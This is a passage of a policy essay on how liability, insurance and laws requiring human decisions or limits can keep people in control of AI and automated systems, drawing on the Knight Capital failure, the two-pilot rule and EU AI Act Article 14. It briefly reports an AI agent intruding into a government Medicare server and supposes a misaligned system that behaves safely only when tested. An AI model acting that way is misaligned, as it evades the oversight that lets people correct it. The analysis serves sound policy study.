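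Losing trust hurts a company that wants Australian customers and data centres, but it doesn't cover the cost of the investigation. Officials had to establish what had happened and bring in the country's cyber-security agency. When Stone asked how much this had cost, nobody could tell him. Unless the government recovers that money, OpenAI pays none of it.

To recover this cost under a negligence rule, the government would have to show that it was careless to run the model with internet access and reduced safeguards. But as Stone points out, AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did and why. Strict liability would make the case much simpler, because the government would only have to prove that the agent caused the cost.

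The long delay also shows that *s* depends on whether anyone finds out. If a rich company has to pay in full for every error traced to it, but people trace only half of its errors, its *s* is 0.5, and in the trading example it would still do better without review. The government learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI went through its records after the attack on Hugging Face and chose to report what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A duty to report would therefore strengthen liability even if the rules about who pays stayed the same.

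Australia's government has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks. The government began a rapid review in September. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department, covered whether current "offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient. The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all in November. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

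One recommendation is that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer need to find a person who intended the intrusion. But the offence would bring criminal law closer to negligence, so they would find it just as difficult to decide which steps were reasonable and to get evidence about them.

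### When the owner can't pay

Even perfect enforcement can't make an owner pay more than it has. If its assets are *A* and the damage is *L*, its loss share can't be higher than

*A* / *L*.

A trading firm with $75,000 in assets can pay at most half of a $150,000 loss, so its *s* is at most 0.5 under any liability rule. It would still earn more without review. Liability could make full review the better choice only if the firm had about $95,000 or more in assets.

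A bankrupt firm also loses its future profits, which gives its shareholders some reason to be careful. But they lose little if they take out the profits each day and can start another company after a bankruptcy. A large company can similarly limit its losses by putting its most dangerous system in a small subsidiary. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but usually only when it has abused the arrangement.

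The limit matters most for catastrophes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an error does $15 billion of damage with a probability of one in a billion, and that the owner has $1 billion. The expected damage is still $15 per decision, but the owner would pay only $1 of it on average. The owner would earn $9,000 a day without review and $680 with it. Full review would be the better choice only if the owner had at least about $9.5 billion. Raising the possible damage to $1.5 trillion wouldn't change the owner's calculation, because it would already lose everything in the smaller disaster. A large enough disaster might also leave no court to hear the claim.

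### Compulsory insurance

One answer is to require owners to insure against damage they couldn't pay for themselves. If the insurer charges according to the risk, the owner pays for possible damage in advance through the premium. In the original trading example, a fair premium would be $15,000 a day without review, more than the $10,000 the trades would bring in. With review, it would be $300, leaving the firm $400 a day.

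This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm reviews its trades. If it can't, and charges everyone $300, a firm that skips review will keep $9,700 a day. Insurance would then make careless delegation even more attractive, although the insurer would compensate victims until it ran out of money.

Insurers also have trouble pricing rare disasters. They usually base premiums on past claims, but they can't check a one-in-a-billion estimate against their records any better than owners can.

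The most serious objection is that many owners may use the same AI system. Suppose an insurer covers 100 grid companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss in a given year. The insurer would pay an average of $1 billion a year. If the companies fail independently, more than five would fail in the same year less than once in a thousand years, so the insurer could manage with a reserve of about $5 billion. If they all run one model with the same flaw, they may all fail in the same year, and the insurer would then need $100 billion. An insurer without that much money would go bankrupt along with its customers.

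One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The law also caps the industry's total liability, which critics call a subsidy because victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap. A similar scheme for AI would pay for medium-sized disasters and give owners a reason to watch one another, but the largest losses would still fall on victims or taxpayers.

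### Punitive damages for near misses

Another option is to collect damages before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, when a small harm reveals a risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

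Suppose an owner with $1 billion runs a system that has 100 near misses for every disaster, and a disaster does $15 billion in damage. Victims of a disaster could recover only $1 billion. To make up the other $14 billion, courts would have to charge the owner $140 million for each near miss. The owner could afford that several times and would have a very strong reason to fix the system after the first charge.

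Weil's proposal might cover cases like the Medicare intrusion. Albanese called the intrusion's direct implications minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. An ordinary award would pay for the time officials spent investigating, while a punitive award would also reflect the harm that an agent able to write files to a government server could have done.

But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. The charge would fall to $14 million if the court assumed 1,000 near misses per disaster, and rise to $1.4 billion if it assumed ten. There are no accident statistics from which to estimate the ratio. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous behaviour, and the US Supreme Court has held that they should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss. A near miss that cost a victim $100,000 would therefore lead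 to damages far below $140 million unless legislators or judges changed the rules.

A high charge would also give companies a reason to hide near misses, which are much easier to hide than disasters. OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion late even without such a charge. Courts or regulators could weaken this incentive by charging much less for incidents that companies report promptly and much more for those they conceal.

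### How insurers could restrain owners

An insurer can influence what an owner delegates to AI by setting prices, refusing to cover some losses, and requiring safeguards. The effect of an exclusion depends on the owner's wealth. If an insurer excludes damage caused by AI, a trading firm with $1 million has to pay for its AI's errors itself, so it will start reviewing the AI's work. A firm with $75,000 still does better without review. It can pay only half of its victims' losses, and no insurer now covers the rest.

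Some insurers have begun to use such exclusions. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude harm arising from generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images or code) from general liability cover. The exclusion probably applies to a payment agent built on a language model, but may not apply to a system that only adjusts the settings of pumps and chillers. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some types of cover, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

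Owners can buy separate policies instead. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. This kind of cover suits frequent errors, because an insurer can measure how often a chatbot is wrong and notice when it gets worse. It is less suited to rare failures, such as a blackout caused by a grid-control system that had run for ten years without error.

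The safeguards an insurer requires may do more than the price of insurance, because the insurer can check them before anything goes wrong. From the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and its customers paid partly for the inspections. An insurer could similarly require the grid company to cap its agent's payments, keep records that the agent can't edit, and run a stand-down drill every quarter. If the company stopped the drills, the insurer might refuse a claim.

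Insurers will tend to require whatever is easy to check, though. They can easily confirm that an employee signed each order, but not that she read it. In the study for Anthropic, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the trading firm's reviewers did no better, fair cover for 100 reviewed trades a day would cost about $1,300 instead of $300. An insurer that counted signatures would charge far too little and reward the firm for a formality. It would do better to slip harmless test errors into the reviewers' work and set the premium by how many they caught.

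Liability and insurance do little to restrain governments. Governments often carry no insurance on the resources they own, and when they pay compensation, taxpayers bear the cost. Courts rarely let people sue over what an army does in combat. If a defence ministry let an AI system choose targets without approval, no insurer would raise its premium, and most of the people the system harmed by mistake would have nobody to claim compensation from.

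## Laws that require a human decision

Liability makes an owner pay after something goes wrong. Legislators can also set rules in advance for how an owner runs a resource, and apply them to all its competitors at once. In the two-firm game, a law requiring both trading firms to review their trades would let each earn 6 instead of 4 without having to trust the other.

### What a law can demand

A decision rule requires a person to make or confirm each decision. An intervention rule lets the machine act by itself but requires a person who can stop or override it. A limit rule requires bounds that the machine can't cross but doesn't require a person.

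| Rule | Main cost to the owner | How an inspector can find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Wages, and decisions that have to wait for a person | Check that somebody was present and signed. It is much harder to establish whether they thought about it. |
| Intervention rule | Training, practice and a working fallback | Order an unannounced drill. |
| Limit rule | Engineering, and profitable actions that the bounds block | Send a test order that breaks the limit, and read the logs. |

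With the original figures, the trading firm earned $2,500 a day without review and $550 with it, so a decision rule would cost it $1,950 a day. An intervention rule might cost it $600 a day, if it pays a supervisor that much to watch the system. A limit that blocked 100 trades a day would cost it only $250 a day, even if the trades were chosen at random. Owners therefore have the most reason to resist decision rules or quietly break them.

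### Two pilots in an airliner

American law requires airlines to fly with at least two pilots. The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots", was the same in early 2026. European rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in every jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

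The law requires two pilots but lets an autopilot do most of the flying at cruising height. It sets the number of pilots because an inspector can check that, but can't see a decision being made. This works better than requiring signatures, because the second pilot has a separate job, which is to watch the first and check what they do. Passengers, cabin crew and airport staff would also eventually notice if a pilot were missing.

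Airlines could save money with fewer pilots. Some long flights carry an extra pilot so the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, these flights might need only two pilots instead of three. Whitley (2022), in *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot*, reported that over 40 countries had asked the UN's aviation body to help make single-pilot flights safe. At the time, EASA thought such services could start in 2027. The Daily Star's *Cathay working with Airbus on single-pilot system for long-haul* quotes Filippo Tomasello, a former EASA official: "If EASA certifies this solution, airlines will use it."

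EASA then commissioned a study of the idea from Dutch and German aerospace centres. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, asked whether a flight with one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as one with two. They used a survey, interviews, earlier research and two simulator experiments, built around shifts in which the second pilot was away for 150 minutes. They found several problems:

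- Nobody checks a lone pilot's choices. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and it stood until the other pilot came back.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The procedure kept that pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most crews found even this hard to follow.
- A fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice an incapacitated colleague in an earlier simulation. Sensors don't yet do this as well, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
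- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than one shift.

Some results favoured the airlines. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments were also small, and manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems. Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

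That finding is weaker than "one pilot is more dangerous", but it was enough to stop the airlines because the law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person. If pilots had needed to prove that a second pilot was necessary, the same evidence might have let the airlines go ahead.

This burden is hard to meet. Suppose one airline flight in five million ends in a fatal accident. By the arithmetic used earlier for simulated emergencies, airlines flying with one pilot would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident before anyone could be fairly confident that they were no less safe. Nobody can run that trial in advance, so the researchers had to go through the second pilot's tasks one at a time and ask what would replace each.

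EASA accepted the result and turned its rule-making towards better cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It will reconsider smaller crews only if that technology proves its worth on those flights. An owner could do the same with an AI system by collecting the evidence while the people it might replace are still doing the job, though the owner would have to pay for both during that time. EASA is also preparing for other uses of AI, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it is moving towards separate requirements for different parts of aviation.

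Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from the change unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators would. New equipment and training would cost money in the meantime. The European pilots' association ECA believes the whole purpose of the plan is to stretch the limits on working hours. If so, airlines need two laws to change before they save any money, which makes the two-pilot rule less likely to be dropped than it would seem on its own.

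Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. When its speed readings failed, two co-pilots were at the controls and the captain was resting. Whitley recounts that the captain reached the cockpit 90 seconds later, when the plane was already in a stall from which it never recovered. The crash is evidence that a crew may have so little time that a resting pilot arrives too late, which is a problem for any law that relies on somebody stepping in. It is poor evidence that two people are enough, since two were already at the controls.

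### Stepping in under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is an intervention rule. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the running of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The developer has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

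- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse what it does;
- halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article obliges the owner to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

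None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act does have such a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for a system that re-routes a city's electricity, presumably because waiting for two people to confirm each change would take too long.

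A stop button is suited to machines that can sit idle. If the grid company halts its AI system, though, something else must immediately start keeping supply equal to demand. The company could keep one person at the button around the clock, which would take about five employees and, at $100,000 each, cost $500,000 a year. In the earlier example, operators who could run the grid by hand cost $40 million a year. Both arrangements might look compliant on paper, since both provide a trained person with formal authority to intervene. A drill would show whether the staff could run the grid without the AI system, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

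Enforcement depends largely on the companies. Developers of infrastructure systems normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but that is after the harm, such as a blackout, has happened. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A grid company with a turnover of €1 billion would risk a fine of up to €30 million, which is less than the operators cost in one year.

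It is also unclear how much of a grid's control system Article 14 covers. The Act's introductory text describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI system that balances the grid is necessary for it to function, so its owner could argue that Article 14 doesn't apply. But the Act's formal definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a court would probably give the definition more weight.

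These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

The delay gives owners sixteen more months to install systems that may never have to comply with Article 14. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

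### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set limits on automated trading through its market access rule. The rule requires a broker that sends orders straight to an exchange to have automatic checks on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the checks must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker must keep direct control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

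Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, broke the rule in 2012 and nearly destroyed itself. Its software was ordinary code and not AI, but the failure is the best-documented example of a machine that acted faster than its owner could respond. The SEC gives most of the sequence:

1. Knight had left an old function, which it no longer meant to use, in the software that routed its orders.
2. In late July, it installed new code in the same router incorrectly.
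3. On the morning of 1 August, the fault generated automatic email alerts before the market opened. Investment Executive reports that Knight failed to act on them.
4. When trading began, some customers' orders triggered the old function. The router could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.
5. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.
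6. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

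Knight had software that monitored its risk, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm hadn't linked it to the router, so orders didn't stop when they passed the firm's capital thresholds. According to the SEC's order, Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed that limit in about one second.

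People were free to intervene the whole time. Knight's technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the orders continued, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. A limit connected to the trading system would have stopped the orders without anyone having to find the fault. Where a machine acts this fast, a limit rule is much better protection than an intervention rule, and a decision rule would have ended that kind of trading.

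Knight also shows that liability can fail to prevent a loss even when the owner bears nearly all of it (a loss share close to 1). The firm hadn't connected a safeguard it already owned. Its managers probably never compared the cost with the risk, because they didn't know about the gap. A law that requires a specific check can help an owner who has overlooked a danger, provided that somebody inspects the check, but nobody did so at Knight until after the loss. The SEC's penalty, in its first case under the rule, was $12 million, less than 3% of the loss.

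Limits only cover what somebody thought to measure, so an AI system could make poor trades while staying within all of them. Grid companies in North America must already run their networks so that they can survive the loss of any single major line or power station, and this rule applies equally whether an AI system or a human is operating the network. But the rule guards against one failure at a time, and a misaligned system with control of the switches could cause two at once.

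### Newer rules for employers and infrastructure

At the end of its 2026 session, California's legislature passed SB 947, which bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If a system was the main evaluator but not the only one, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and workers can find out that AI was involved and ask for the data behind it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours*, an article reproduced on a senator's page.

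If a law only bans decisions made by AI alone, an employer could comply by having a manager click "accept", and people who approve requests all day soon stop checking them. While SB 947 was still before the legislature, PYMNTS reported that the bill would require the reviewer to have supporting evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or witness interviews. A manager could still write an evaluation to match the system's recommendation, but that takes more effort than a click and leaves a document that a lawyer can question.

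The right to see the data may matter even more. A worker who has lost a job has a strong reason to ask how the decision was made, so the state doesn't have to discover every breach itself. People who depend on a power grid have no similar prompt to ask, because nobody tells them when a machine has disconnected their street or nearly done so.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he objected that the bill was too broad, duplicated existing rules and could harm Californian businesses. That version also covered work schedules, but supporters narrowed the 2026 bill to focus on discipline and dismissal to get it through the legislature.

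State rules on AI in infrastructure require much less. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 comes closest to requiring a shutdown plan. An early draft would have required owners of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control. The final law instead requires them to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A careful owner would include a shutdown plan in that policy, but a grid company could comply with a well-written policy without ever practising a shutdown. Most of the act protects private use of computing from government restrictions.

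Older rules that never mention AI may currently do more than AI laws to keep people involved. North American reliability standards require grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. A company that dismissed its whole control room would violate these standards. But it could keep the operators and let an AI system make nearly all of their decisions, because the standards cover who staffs the desks.

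### Laws that give authority to AI

Some governments are moving in the opposite direction and removing the requirement for a person. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its normal rules for the purpose and attached conditions:

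- The system can only renew a prescription that a clinician has already written.
- It handles about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections.
- Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone in that class.
- It passes uncertain cases to a doctor.
- The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

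The trial therefore requires a human decision at first and, after a test, relies on limits instead. The limits are sensible, since a wrong renewal of a blood-pressure tablet is usually a small and correctable mistake. The test is less convincing, because even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Utah can accept that risk for blood-pressure tablets, but such a test would be a very poor basis for giving an AI system control of a power grid.

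A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state allowed it and the federal drug regulator had approved the system. Britain has already passed a similar law for driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car isn't criminally responsible for how it drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the system is responsible for how the car drives during that time. To be authorised, the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

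This is almost the same standard that kept the second pilot in the cockpit. A rule that requires a person "unless the machine is equally safe" protects human control only until someone shows that the machine is equally safe. That is reasonable for ordinary accidents, because a safety record measures them, but it offers little protection against a misaligned system that can recognise when it is being tested and behave safely only then.

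### Why some rules last and others weaken

A rule lasts longer when breaches are easy to see, as two American rules about pilots show. Airliners have kept two pilots for decades. Some small Cessna business jets also need two, but in 1984 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to grant exemptions so that one pilot could fly them. According to the agency's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), it did so because no data specifically showed that safety would suffer, and because the exemptions would give operators more flexibility and lower costs. Pilots had to meet special training conditions in return.

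The FAA reviewed those conditions in 2024, after it learned that some organisations were training pilots under somebody else's exemption. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that the FAA found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders in the review, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The FAA calculated that the exempted jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar models designed for one pilot. It ended the exemptions in September 2026.

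Everyone on board an airliner would notice an empty pilot's seat, but a false training record can go unnoticed until somebody asks to see it. Most proposed conditions on AI systems rely on similar records, such as risk policies, test results and certificates of training, so violations could go unnoticed in the same way.

The accident comparison counts aircraft rather than hours flown, so the gap would shrink if the exempted jets flew more. AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two industry groups made this kind of objection, asked for the data and requested a delay of at least 90 days. Within weeks, FAA head Bryan Bedford was willing to consider another route back to single-pilot flying. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* quotes his condition, which is again "an equivalent level of safety". The campaign to restore the exemptions,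 which two fatal crashes had helped to end, started almost immediately.

Licensed professions defend rules that protect their jobs. Travel Weekly quotes the president of an American pilots' union, Jason Ambrosi, who complained of "aggressive corporate lobbying targeting regulators around the world". Another pilots' representative accused EASA and Airbus of working too closely together. Both have an interest in keeping two pilots employed, and EASA's study later went against the manufacturers, so the accusation now looks weaker. Still, an organised profession ensures that someone with money and expertise reads each proposal. Even so, a profession can lose jobs to technology. Whitley notes that an airliner in the 1950s typically carried a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator as well as two pilots, and that technology gradually made the first three redundant. AI agents that pay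 invoices or balance a grid will often replace people who have no such union.

It is harder for owners to comply in name only when an inspector is on site. American nuclear power stations must have a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and the federal regulator keeps resident inspectors at each plant who can walk into the control room and watch. No regulator keeps resident inspectors to watch AI systems in other infrastructure. Covering thousands of owners this way would be expensive, but covering only the few whose failure could black out a region would be quite affordable.

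Rules are easiest to weaken before they take effect, when nobody yet relies on them and companies can point to the cost of getting ready. The EU postponed Article 14 just days before it was due to apply. In 2025, Colorado's legislature delayed the state's main AI law by five months, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The two-pilot rule is harder to weaken because airlines have long built their training, rosters and aircraft around it.

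Owners can also avoid some of these laws by moving. An airline can't easily escape the two-pilot rule by registering its planes elsewhere, because it has to land in countries that enforce the rule. A trading firm has more choice about where it trades, and a company that wants to test AI prescribing can go to Utah. A power grid has to stay where its customers are, so a state that regulates how its grid runs has little reason to worry that the owner will move it.

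Weapons fall outside most of these laws. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open whether a person must approve each attack. The directive is also an internal policy, so a defence secretary could rewrite it to give an AI system more authority without asking Congress.
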